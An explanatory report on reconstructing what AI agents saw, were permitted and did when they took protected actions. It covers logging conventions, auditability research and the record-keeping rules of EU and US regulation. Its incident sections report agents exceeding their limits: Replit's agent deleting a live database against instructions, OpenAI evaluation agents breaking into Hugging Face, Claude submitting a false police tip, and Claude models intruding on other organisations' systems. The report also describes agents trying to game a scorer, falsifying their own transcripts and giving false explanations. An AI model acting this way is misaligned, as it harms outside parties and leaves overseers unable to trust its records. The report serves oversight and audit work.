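# Context reconstruction: recovering what an AI agent saw, was allowed and did when it took a protected action

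## What it means to reconstruct an agent's context

Context reconstruction means using records to recover the circumstances in which an AI agent took an action: the instructions and documents it read, the model and settings that produced the decision, and the rules and permissions that applied. An AI agent is a system that lets a language model operate software tools, so it can search a database, send an email, delete files or pay a bill as well as write text. Organisations reconstruct context when an action goes wrong, or when an auditor, customer or regulator asks about it, often months later. By then, people may have edited the documents the agent read, and the provider may have replaced the model. Recovering the circumstances therefore depends mostly on what the organisation kept at the time.

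### How an agent takes one step

A language model produces only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a model that "uses a tool" only emits a structured request, and other software carries it out. Engineers call the software around the model the harness.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles an input from standing instructions, tool definitions, notes on permissions and the working environment, and the user's message. The model then generates either a final reply or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. If it generates a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the result to the input and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting another tool.

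Codex resends the conversation with every request instead of relying on the provider's server to remember it. Apart from what it learned in training, the model therefore has only a definite body of text to go on at each step, and someone could in principle save a copy. Saving the right copy takes some care. The harness does not control every word, because OpenAI's server arranges the parts of the input and supplies the content of the system message. In a long task, Codex also performs compaction, replacing earlier material with a shorter version once the text passes a set length, so a full transcript of the task differs from what the model received at a late step. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's side, and Anthropic's servers may search several times before the customer's own software receives anything.

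### A payment of $48,000

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for $48,000 arrives. Over a few steps, the harness puts four things into the model's input: the invoice, the supplier's entry in the vendor database, a note the agent saved during an earlier task, and the company's payment policy. The model requests a call to the payment tool, the harness executes it, and the bank moves the money to an account that does not belong to the supplier. Months later, the supplier asks why it has not been paid.

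Several explanations fit these facts. A fraudster may have forged the invoice, or someone may have altered the vendor record. The remembered note may have contained an old account number, or one that an attacker planted. The policy may have required a manager's approval that nobody gave, or no approval at all. Each explanation involves a different fault and a different person to fix it, so the company needs to know which is true.

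It opens the agent's log and finds a payment call at 14:02.

| What the log holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| The payment tool's name and the time of the call | The payee, the account number and the amount |
| An identifier for the call | The bank's response |
| The model's name and the length of its input and output | The invoice, vendor record, note and policy as the model received them |
| The fact that the model stopped in order to call a tool | Who had authority over the payment, and whether anyone approved it |

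Default settings can produce a log this thin. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for the records that software keeps of its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording a tool's name and the call's identifier, but a developer must opt in to record the arguments and results. The conventions also advise against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, since these are sensitive and often large. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the sample record of a tool call with content capture off contains only the tool's name and type, the kind of operation and the call's identifier. An engineer checking whether the payment service is slow needs little more, but the company's investigator needs nearly all of the missing instructions, inputs and outputs.

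Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies. They credit a logging method with capturing inputs and results only if it keeps the content itself, not just identifiers, timestamps and status codes. They also warn that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. In the payment example, the company could add the duration, cost and token count of every step to its log and still not know which account number the model received.

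The payment is a *protected action*, one that an organisation has marked in advance as needing extra control and evidence because it is costly, hard to undo or regulated. The term was already used in access management by 2023. *Conditional Access for Protected Actions is Now Generally Available!* (Gupta and Rai, 2023) describes a feature of Microsoft's identity service Entra that lets organisations require stronger checks before administrators carry out high-stakes operations.

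The *action context* is everything relevant to an agent's action at the time: instructions, inputs, memory, tool results, the model and its settings, the rules in force, and the authority and approvals behind the action. It can include information that was never in the model's input. For example, a manager may have approved an invoice in a separate system, and the payment tool may enforce a spending limit that the model never received. *Context reconstruction* means recovering all of this afterwards from records, without relying on the agent's own account.

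### The same problem with an answer

Some AI systems answer questions but take no actions. Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant how many days of unused leave she can carry into the next year. The assistant retrieves the leave policy and replies that the limit is ten. Two months later, the personnel department lowers the limit in the policy to five. When she asks for her ten days, her manager opens the policy, sees the limit of five, and concludes that the assistant made a mistake. The answer was correct when the assistant gave it, but a saved copy of her question and the reply cannot prove that.

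The manager lacks the *answer context*: the question, the material the assistant retrieved, the asker's access rights, and the model and settings. According to a commentary published by ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, a stored prompt and answer are a transcript rather than an audit trail. An audit trail would also show who made the request, what data the system retrieved, whether the requester was entitled to it, which controls were in force, and which versions of the model, configuration and data were active.

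Access rights belong in that list even though they do not affect whether an answer is correct. In the commentary's example, an assistant accurately answers a question about executive pay using data that the person asking had no right to see, and nothing in the wording of the answer reveals the failure.

### Four questions that people often confuse

An investigator who asks for "the full story" of the $48,000 payment is asking four questions: what happened, what was in the agent's context, whether it would act the same way again, and why it acted. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates similar questions for trading agents and treats authorisation as a question of its own. The questions require different evidence, and a good answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

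Establishing what happened requires evidence from outside the agent. The harness can record that it sent a payment request, but the bank's records show which account received the money. In a fictional case that Ren and colleagues use throughout their survey, an agent's books show 3,000 shares of a stock while the broker's statement shows 2,800, because the broker filled only part of an order. A record that the receiving system keeps and the agent cannot change settles such a disagreement.

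Context reconstruction recovers what the agent had in front of it when it acted. For the invoice, this would include the exact text of the vendor record and the remembered note as they appeared in the model's input just before 14:02. Today's vendor record is not a substitute, because it may have changed since then.

Even a perfect answer would not show what influenced the model, because material can reach a model without affecting what it does. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents in a set of benchmark runs later used, on average, only 27% of the text their tools returned, and never used 36% of the tool outputs. The same problem arises with memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) describes a recorder that ties each remembered item to the particular model call that carried it. Such a record would let the company establish that the note was in the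 input when the model requested the payment, but would not by itself show that the account number came from the note.

Finding out whether the agent would act the same way again requires rerunning it, and the result describes how the agent tends to behave. Models do not reliably repeat a decision even on identical inputs, so if the records show that the agent paid the wrong supplier, a second run that pays the right one would not show that those records are wrong.

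Why the agent acted is the hardest of the four to establish, partly because an explanation is easy to get. The investigator can ask the agent or read the explanation it wrote at the time, and either will probably sound plausible even if it is false. Ren and colleagues treat such explanations as claims to test. They cite an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it, and a live trading contest in which a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

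Commercial descriptions of agent records sometimes confuse why an agent acted with what information it had. Context's *Two records of every action* (2026), a software vendor's account of its own product, treats the trace as the answer to why an agent did something. The trace consists of the stored prompt, retrieved material and model version, which are records of what the model received and produced. These records help explain why the agent acted, mainly by ruling explanations out. If the vendor record in the model's input held the correct account number and the note held the wrong one, the company can stop looking for a tampered database and start asking where the note came from. That may be all it needs to prevent a second loss, but it can still only infer what caused the model's choice.

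### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Recovering the context does not by itself establish whether anyone broke a rule or who is responsible for the loss. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the organisation's goal, and it means that someone reviewing the system afterwards can tell whether it followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that review. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

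Context reconstruction is part of auditing, and how well it works depends on how auditable the system is. For the invoice, it would recover the payment policy in force that afternoon and any approval on file. An auditor would still have to judge whether the payment complied, and whether the fault lay with the agent, the employee who maintained the vendor record or the manager who approved the payment.

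Nian and colleagues illustrate the dependence with an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions, but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, or that a person approved a modified version on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the two logged actions cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy.

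Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition, given how they define the words, and a sceptic could reply that companies settle disputes on imperfect evidence every day. The claim is stronger as a point about timing, because an investigator can use only evidence that was captured and has survived. If the harness discarded the remembered note at 14:03, an investigator can't recover its text three months later unless another copy exists.

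### An unsettled vocabulary

No standard defines "context reconstruction", and papers from 2026 use related terms for different things. Nian and colleagues use *action recoverability* for whether a usable record of the relevant actions exists. An entry that shows a database call without its arguments or results does not qualify. They distinguish auditability from observability, which in engineering means being able to tell what a system is doing from the data it emits. Ren and colleagues extend observability to include records that auditors can use as evidence. Their term *decision reconstruction* also covers why the agent acted and whether it would do the same again.

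*DNative-Twin* (2026) defines *decision reconstructability* as the ability to recover the path that led to a decision, including the evidence, tools and constraints along the way. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) breaks the idea into separate properties of a decision and compares how much of each a reader can recover from the records of different vendors' agent software. *ContextNest* (2026) approaches the subject through document management. It uses the term *context governance*, and calls the trace of which documents and versions an agent received an *evidence bundle*.

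The sharpest conflict in terminology is over the word "reconstructability". In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an auditor who holds only part of the evidence can still succeed by establishing a bound, which means showing that the agents did nothing outside a certain set of actions. Suppose the paying company has lost the remembered note but can prove that the agent made no payment that day except the one for $48,000. That could count as a success under the paper's definition, but context reconstruction would fail because part of the agent's context is gone.

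The term "replay" needs the same caution. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) scores *counterfactual replayability*, which is whether someone could rerun a recorded decision with one condition changed. Its method checks whether the stored evidence meets six preconditions, including the exact model version, the full input and the permissions in force. It then rates a replay as possible, degraded or impossible, without rerunning anything. A rating of "possible" means that the necessary records exist, but it doesn't show what the agent would do on a second run.

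## Choosing the protected actions, and why most of the context is not enough

Keeping enough evidence to reconstruct an action costs money, and the evidence often contains confidential text. An organisation therefore has to decide which actions justify keeping it before its agents take them. It can list everything the agent can change, then rate each item by the harm a mistake could do. The ratings are a matter of judgement, so two companies could reasonably end up with different lists of protected actions.

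### Listing what the agent can change

The list of protected actions should start from the agent's permissions, not its job description. The company in the invoice example might describe its agent as one that pays suppliers, but the agent's credentials may also let it edit the vendor database, save notes used in later tasks, send email from a company address and export payment histories. All of these actions belong on the list, even if no one expects the agent to take them.

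Whoever lists what an agent can do has to break broad tools down by asking what the agent could change with each one, and for whom. An agent can use a web browser to buy goods, cancel a subscription or file a complaint with a public authority, so an entry that reads "uses the browser" doesn't help in deciding what to protect.

Some protected actions are not ordinary tool calls. Nian and colleagues include approvals and delegation (one agent handing a task to another) among the "policy-relevant actions" that an auditor needs on record, alongside external requests, file operations and database queries. Reading confidential material also belongs on the list, because nobody can undo the disclosure once an agent has shown a salary file to the wrong employee.

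### Rating each action

Five ratings cover most of what matters: whether the organisation can reverse the action, how large the loss could be, how many people it affects, whether a law requires a record or an explanation, and whether small actions of the same kind add up to a large one. Part of the result for the paying company might look like this.

| Action | Reversible? | Possible loss | People affected | Legal duty | Adds up? | Protected? |
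|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Rarely, once the money has moved | Tens of thousands of dollars | The supplier | Accounting rules | Yes | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but not the payments made meanwhile | Every later payment | The supplier | Accounting rules | Yes | Yes |
| Send a customer's data outside the company | No | Hard to price | The customer | Data-protection law | Yes | Yes |
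| Refund up to $40 | Rarely | $40 | One customer | Accounting rules | Yes | Yes, as a series |
| Move an internal meeting | Yes | An hour of staff time | A few employees | None | Hardly | No |

Reversibility is easy to overrate. A deleted database is recoverable only if someone has checked that the backup works and can restore it before customers suffer. The rating for loss should reflect the worst plausible case, because disputes tend to arise over unusual invoices. The people affected may include outsiders who have never dealt with the organisation and don't know that it runs an agent.

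An action's worst rating should decide whether it is protected, not its average. Suppose the company scores each action from 1 to 5, and sending one customer's medical file to a stranger scores 5 for reversibility, 5 for legal duty, 1 for loss, 1 for people affected and 2 for accumulation. The average is 2.8, so a change to an office software setting that scores 3 on everything would rank above it.

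Accumulation is the easiest rating to overlook because it does not show up in any single action. An agent that wrongly grants 3,000 refunds of $40 has given away $120,000. If the company protects only payments above $5,000, ten payments of $4,800 will move $48,000 without triggering the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the total for each payee over a period. The company also needs to keep the context from the first payment onwards, because it cannot capture the context of earlier payments after the total has passed the limit.

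The list needs another look whenever the agent gains a tool or a permission.

### A list that is too wide or too narrow

If the company protects almost every action, it collects many private messages, contracts and customer records, which a thief could steal and which it may have no right to keep. People also take extra controls less seriously when they face them constantly. A manager who must approve 400 actions a day, at one minute each, would need more than six hours and would soon stop reading the requests. An investigator would then find an approval on file for every action but could not use it as evidence that anyone had reviewed the request.

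A narrow list of protected actions causes no problems at first. The problem appears months later, when someone asks about an action that nobody thought worth protecting and its context usually cannot be recovered. This is a reason to include doubtful cases and remove them later. The reason is weaker where the context contains sensitive personal data, because a leak cannot be undone either.

A company can make the choice of protected actions less critical by keeping a basic log of every action, with its arguments and result, and saving the full context only for the protected ones. If an unprotected action later causes trouble, the company at least knows that it happened.

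### What investigators recovered in three incidents

In July 2025, the AI coding assistant of Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* scores how complete the public record of the case is. It treats the deletion itself as recoverable, but expresses less confidence that the record can show who authorised the action, which policy applied and what reasoning led to it. Replit's internal records may contain more than the public ones.

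The missing parts matter to anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because the same log entry for the deletion could have different causes that need different fixes. The model may have had the instruction in its input when it requested the deletion, and acted against it. Compaction may have removed the instruction earlier in the task, or a later message may have seemed to lift it.

Investigators had far more evidence a year later, when agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how staff used AI to reconstruct a timeline within hours from more than 17,000 logged events. They still did not know which model was behind the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI connected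 the break-in with its own agents only on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so. OpenAI's technical report later attributed much of the activity to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved.

Hugging Face published a fuller account on July 27, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. While stopping the attack, staff had retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside server, and they matched these against the platform's logs. They deciphered most of the agents' encrypted payloads and established that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets. The 17,600 actions are only those that staff could recover,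 and the total is unknown, so the share recovered cannot be calculated.

The logs showed less clearly who had acted and why. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, then sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. It also puts the number of attackers at roughly 700, when people had previously believed there were one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

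METR's view of the motive is still an inference, but it rests on better evidence than Hugging Face's. Someone who accepted METR's view would lock away the solutions, as Hugging Face's account implies, but would also look at the scoring and at the impossible tasks that many of the agents had received by mistake.

Even METR's material was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and METR could not explain why many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts only after METR had pointed out gaps in the earlier ones. In late September, a group of outside researchers was still reporting previously unknown behaviour from public traces of the attack, in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how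 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

Anthropic, by contrast, had good records of an incident but did not know about it. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The company found the tip in its test logs ten weeks later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

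Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) includes the model's task, its standing instructions and the wording of the tip, all of which Anthropic could recover by then. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", but the website contained no description of the perpetrator. To establish this mismatch, Anthropic had to know what was on the page as well as what the model submitted.

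Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that they then found it in the website's files, marked as spam. The police therefore also had a record, which confirmed Anthropic's account from a source the agent could not change. But neither set of records was useful until somebody checked it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

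The instructions help explain how the tip came about. They prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms, so the model had to judge what counted as destructive. A list of protected actions that included submitting forms to outside websites could have alerted someone to the tip the same day.

Anthropic withholds some details of its cases, partly because the affected organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot check its reconstructions as closely as the one from Hugging Face. Anthropic also describes the cases as those identified "to date", so the total may rise.

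### One missing field can leave a rule undecided

In all three incidents, investigators needed more than a list of actions, but this does not show that they needed nearly all of the context. The clearest argument for needing nearly all of it is a short formal result in the paper by Nian and colleagues.

The result concerns rules that a program can check against a record, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a rule can lead to three verdicts: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record does not contain enough to decide. Nian and colleagues write the last verdict as ⊥. Let π be the rule, F the set of fields needed to decide it, and L the record. Let S be the set of steps whose recorded fields could help to decide the rule, and suppose S contains at least one step. Their Proposition 1 then amounts to this:

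If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥.

Suppose the paying company requires a manager's approval before any payment above $10,000. An auditor checking the $48,000 payment needs the amount, the time of the payment, and the time and content of any approval. The company's log has the payee, the amount, the account number, the bank's response and the full text of the model's input, but the harness never records approvals. A payment that a manager approved at 14:00 and a payment that nobody approved would leave identical entries. Any check that uses only those entries must produce the same result for both payments, so it cannot be correct for both, however many more payments the company logs in the same format.

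Leaving out one field can make many rules impossible to check. If eight of the company's twenty payment rules depend on approval, an auditor without the approval field can check at most 60% of the twenty.

If the harness leaves an approval field blank when there is nothing to record, a blank could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that the software failed to record an approval. The harness could write "no approval requested" instead. Nian and colleagues raise the same ambiguity about whole phases of a task, and suggest that software may need to mark when each phase begins and ends.

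Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is not deep, and it follows almost directly from calling a field "required". It applies only to the record in hand, so a manager's email in another system could still settle the question once an investigator finds it and ties it to the payment. A field that is essential to one rule can also be irrelevant to another. For example, an investigator doesn't need the approval to establish whether the account number was correct.

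The proposition is therefore a reason to keep every field that a foreseeable rule or question depends on, but not to keep everything. The percentage of fields kept is an unreliable measure of a log's usefulness. For someone asking about approval, a log with a third of the fields, including approvals, is better than one with 95% of the fields but no approvals. The company does not know in advance which question a dispute will raise, so it has to keep the fields needed to answer each foreseeable one.

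### Gaps gather where things go wrong

A company that recovers 98% of its protected actions may recover a smaller share of the ones that people dispute, because the gaps are probably not random. According to Nian and colleagues, records of agents often omit or poorly represent errors, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.

A log can be incomplete for ordinary reasons. The harness may crash before writing its last entries, or software that retries failed calls may keep only the attempt that succeeded. Suppose the bank makes the $48,000 payment but its reply never arrives, so the harness sends the request again and the bank pays a second time. If that retry also replaces the first attempt in the log, the log shows one payment of $48,000 while the bank's statement shows $96,000 leaving the account.

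Handoffs between agents lose context in a different way. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to another. The second agent uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task, so an investigator would miss where the action came from.

In disputed cases, someone may also have a reason to alter the record. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, so their wish to cheat the test also gave them a motive to damage the evidence. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified passages, all of them small.

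An invented example shows how much clustering can matter. Of a company's 10,000 protected actions, 200 involve a crash, a retry or a handoff. The company recovers half of those 200 and 99.5% of the rest, or 98.5% overall. If half of all disputes concern the 200, the company can recover only about 75% of the disputed actions.

Conspicuous attacks have the reverse effect because they prompt people to preserve evidence. Hugging Face obtained some of the agents' logs only because its staff were fighting the intrusion at the time. Quiet failures, such as a duplicate payment, don't prompt anyone to do this. The evidence for clustering comes from how logging software behaves and from a few incidents, not from counts across many disputes. The amount of clustering will vary between companies, and a company can measure its own by checking the troubled actions separately.

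### Rare cases and small failure rates

Serious incidents can be extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

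With four incidents in 481 million transcripts, a good average can easily mislead. A system that lost one transcript in every 10,000 would look excellent, but it would lose about 48,000 of these transcripts, possibly including all four incidents.

If the losses were random, each incident would have a one in 10,000 chance of disappearing, and the chance of losing all four would be negligible. Rarity alone is therefore a weak argument for near-complete recovery. It becomes a strong one when gaps and serious cases share a cause, as may have happened with the transcripts Anthropic missed. The company had not recognised that those transcripts involved internet access, and all four incidents occurred when a model had internet access by mistake. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but its search failed to find them, so someone investigating only the search results would still have missed the incident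 they contained.

The rarity of serious cases also makes a weakness in reconstructing them hard to notice. If one protected action in 10,000 is serious, a random check of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including no serious cases. The company could pass such a check year after year without learning whether it can reconstruct the actions it most needs to explain.

### When an action log and a named owner are enough

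A manager might object that context reconstruction is unnecessary because the company already logs what its agents do and has a named employee who answers for each one. If a payment goes wrong, the log shows the payment and the employee has to put it right. This approach is cheap, avoids storing confidential text, and gives the employee a reason to be careful. It also avoids a long argument about what caused the model's choice, which even a complete context may not settle.

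The manager is largely right about containing the damage. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials while it still did not know which model it was dealing with. It needed to know what the agents had done and touched, and its logs were good enough to show this.

Making an employee answerable for the agent does not give her the information she needs to explain the payment or prevent another one. She cannot tell from the log alone which fault to repair, and the agent may pay the same fraudster again next month. She may also be the wrong person to hold responsible, if another team's agent started the task. If the dispute is about approval, a log that doesn't record approvals cannot settle it, whoever owns the agent.

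An action log with a named owner is enough when the company would respond the same way whatever the cause. This is true of actions that staff can quickly reverse, that cost little even in total, that affect nobody outside the company and that the company has no legal duty to explain. Examples are moving a meeting, renaming a file in a system that keeps old versions, and restarting a test server. The log must still contain the details staff need to reverse the action, such as a file's old name. If the agent keeps moving the wrong meetings, undoing each mistake is no longer enough, and the company has a reason to start keeping the context.

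## What laws and supervisors require to be recoverable

An organisation must keep any record of an action that the law requires, however it rates the risk. Some laws require a record only of events, such as the fact that an agent sent a payment at 14:02. Others also require parts of the context, such as the instructions that led to the payment, and a few require the reasons for the action. The European Union's AI Act mostly requires records of events. A 2012 American rule on derivatives trading requires the most context.

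### Logging under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are either safety-related parts of regulated products (Annex I) or systems for sensitive uses (Annex III). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of sensitive uses.

The Act's record-keeping provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the company that supplies the system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) monitor it. Beyond that, the required detail depends on the system's purpose. A provider could read the article as requiring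 the time and type of each tool call, but not the text in the model's input.

Article 12 lists fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. An equivalent log for the $48,000 payment would name the vendor database, hold the invoice and identify the manager who checked it. That covers a useful part of the action context but omits the model version and what the database contained at the time. Article 12's list also omits input that produced no match, so someone investigating a missed suspect might have nothing to examine.

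Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep their logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers and deployers must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless another law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

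Providers and deployers are responsible only for logs under their own control. If an agent uses a search tool that another firm runs, the search log may be outside their control. The Act requires a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers of models and tools on the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the provider could use that agreement to obtain such logs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

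None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

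Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only a standard on quality management. A provider designing a log in December 2026 therefore has no official list of fields to follow.

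The amendment also gives new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly. For those systems, the Office can demand access and explanations and order a company to retain any data the Office needs to assess compliance, though such an order cannot recover data already deleted. It can fine a company up to five years after an infringement, or later if the infringement continued. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have to defend itself four years later without them.

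For most kinds of Annex III system, Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on the system for a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer could provide this without knowing what caused the model's output.

### Reconstructing a trade

Financial regulators required firms to be able to reconstruct transactions long before AI agents existed. One of the most detailed duties applies to US dealers in swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments tied to something like an interest rate. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, quotes the statute behind this duty as requiring a "complete audit trail for conducting comprehensive and accurate trade reconstructions".

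eCFR's *Daily trading records*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out what this means. For every swap, the dealer must keep all the information needed to reconstruct the trade, in a form that staff can search by transaction and by counterparty. The required records follow the trade from beginning to end:

- **Before the trade:** all written and spoken communications about quotes, instructions and prices that led to it, including phone calls and chat messages, with the time of each quotation to the nearest minute.
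- **At the trade:** every term of the contract, the price, the counterparty, the governing agreement, a unique identifier and the time.
- **After the trade:** confirmations, amendments, valuations and other later events.
- **In the ledgers:** payments, transfers of collateral and the swap's daily value.

Of the records these rules require, the communications before a trade are the closest to an agent's action context. A log of completed swaps would show that a dealer agreed to a price, but the recorded call may show that the client asked for a different one. Similarly, the paying company would keep the invoice, the messages about it and the instructions the agent received, all linked to the payment by an identifier.

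Even this rule doesn't cover everything a dealer saw. If she read a misleading news report before agreeing to a price and never discussed it, the rule on communications doesn't require a copy of the report. It might not require a copy of a note from an agent's memory either. The rule also doesn't require the dealer to write down why she made the trade.

eCFR's *Records; retention and inspection* sets a deadline for some dealers to deliver records, but not to reconstruct events from them. A dealer based abroad has 72 hours to deliver them to a place in the United States that the regulator chooses. Dealers based in the United States must keep their records open to inspection, but the rule gives them no deadline in hours. Every dealer must also list, for each office, the people who can explain its records without delay. Such a list could also help a company that uses AI agents, since the engineer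 who designed a log may have left by the time anyone needs to read it.

A companion rule, § 1.31, requires dealers to keep most records of a swap until five years after it ends, but recordings of phone calls for only one year. The recording of the call that led to a ten-year swap, and with it much of the context, may therefore be gone nine years before the swap ends, even though the record of the swap survives.

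### Brokers and trading algorithms

US rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, focus on orders. According to Ren and colleagues, these rules and the market's order audit trails together let a supervisor reconstruct who ordered what and when. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep order records for at least three years and their main ledgers for six. These records mostly describe events, although they also identify some of the people responsible.

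RTS 6 supplements MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, with rules for algorithmic trading. It requires firms to test their algorithms before deployment, apply controls before each trade, monitor trading as it happens and keep records of it. For every material change to the software, a firm must be able to establish what changed, when, who made it and who approved it. High-frequency traders must keep their order records for five years.

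The record of software changes lets an investigator work out which version of the algorithm placed an order, which a list of orders would not show. This works well when the firm controls the software. A firm whose agent uses a model on a vendor's servers can record changes to its own harness, but may not know when the vendor changes the model.

### What the financial rules assume

Ren and colleagues argue that the financial rules rest on three assumptions, none of which holds for agents. One is that someone has written down the logic behind a decision. A conventional payment program might contain the instruction "pay if the invoice matches the purchase order", and a reviewer could read it and check whether the program followed it. With an agent, the reviewer has no such instruction to inspect and has only the agent's own explanation, which is unreliable.

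The rules also assume that the system's state, meaning whatever it carries over from one decision to the next, is the firm's own book of positions, which staff reconcile every day. An agent also carries memories between sessions, and someone can corrupt these without triggering the firm's risk controls. The paying company could reconcile its bank account every evening and never notice a wrong account number in the agent's notes. The error would show up only after a payment had used that number, and it would look like an ordinary payment to an unfamiliar account.

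The remaining assumption is repeatability, meaning that a validated version will do the same thing on the same inputs until the firm makes a controlled change. If that holds, the firm can reproduce a decision from the saved inputs and program version when a supervisor asks. But an agent may decide differently on a second run, and a vendor's update may replace the model the firm validated.

The argument applies better to the rules for algorithms than to those for swap dealers. A human dealer's reasoning was never written in code, she remembers things that are not in the firm's books, and she might quote a different price tomorrow. The swap rule addresses this by requiring the firm to keep the communications around her decision. That probably makes it a better model for agents than a rule that relies on inspecting software, though a supervisor can also question the dealer under oath.

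The main US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving, according to Ren and colleagues. This guidance, SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. SR 11-7 had set the standard for how banks validated and monitored their models for more than a decade.

Other laws still apply to a bank despite this exclusion. A swap dealer that lets an agent trade must still be able to reconstruct the trade, because the rule covers every swap the dealer executes. But the bank has no model-risk guidance on how to validate an agent, including which of the agent's memories and settings to preserve for a later review.

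The survey by Ren and colleagues describes a briefing on algorithmic trading from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority. In it, ESMA holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from others and extends its expectations on governance and explainability to AI. The expectation of explainability comes closer to requiring reasons than the American rules on order records do.

### Voluntary principles and draft standards

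In 2026, researchers, AI developers and officials from several countries worked together on ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including auditability, traceable identity and human oversight. The principles are not binding, and a company that accepts auditability as a goal still has to decide which fields to keep.

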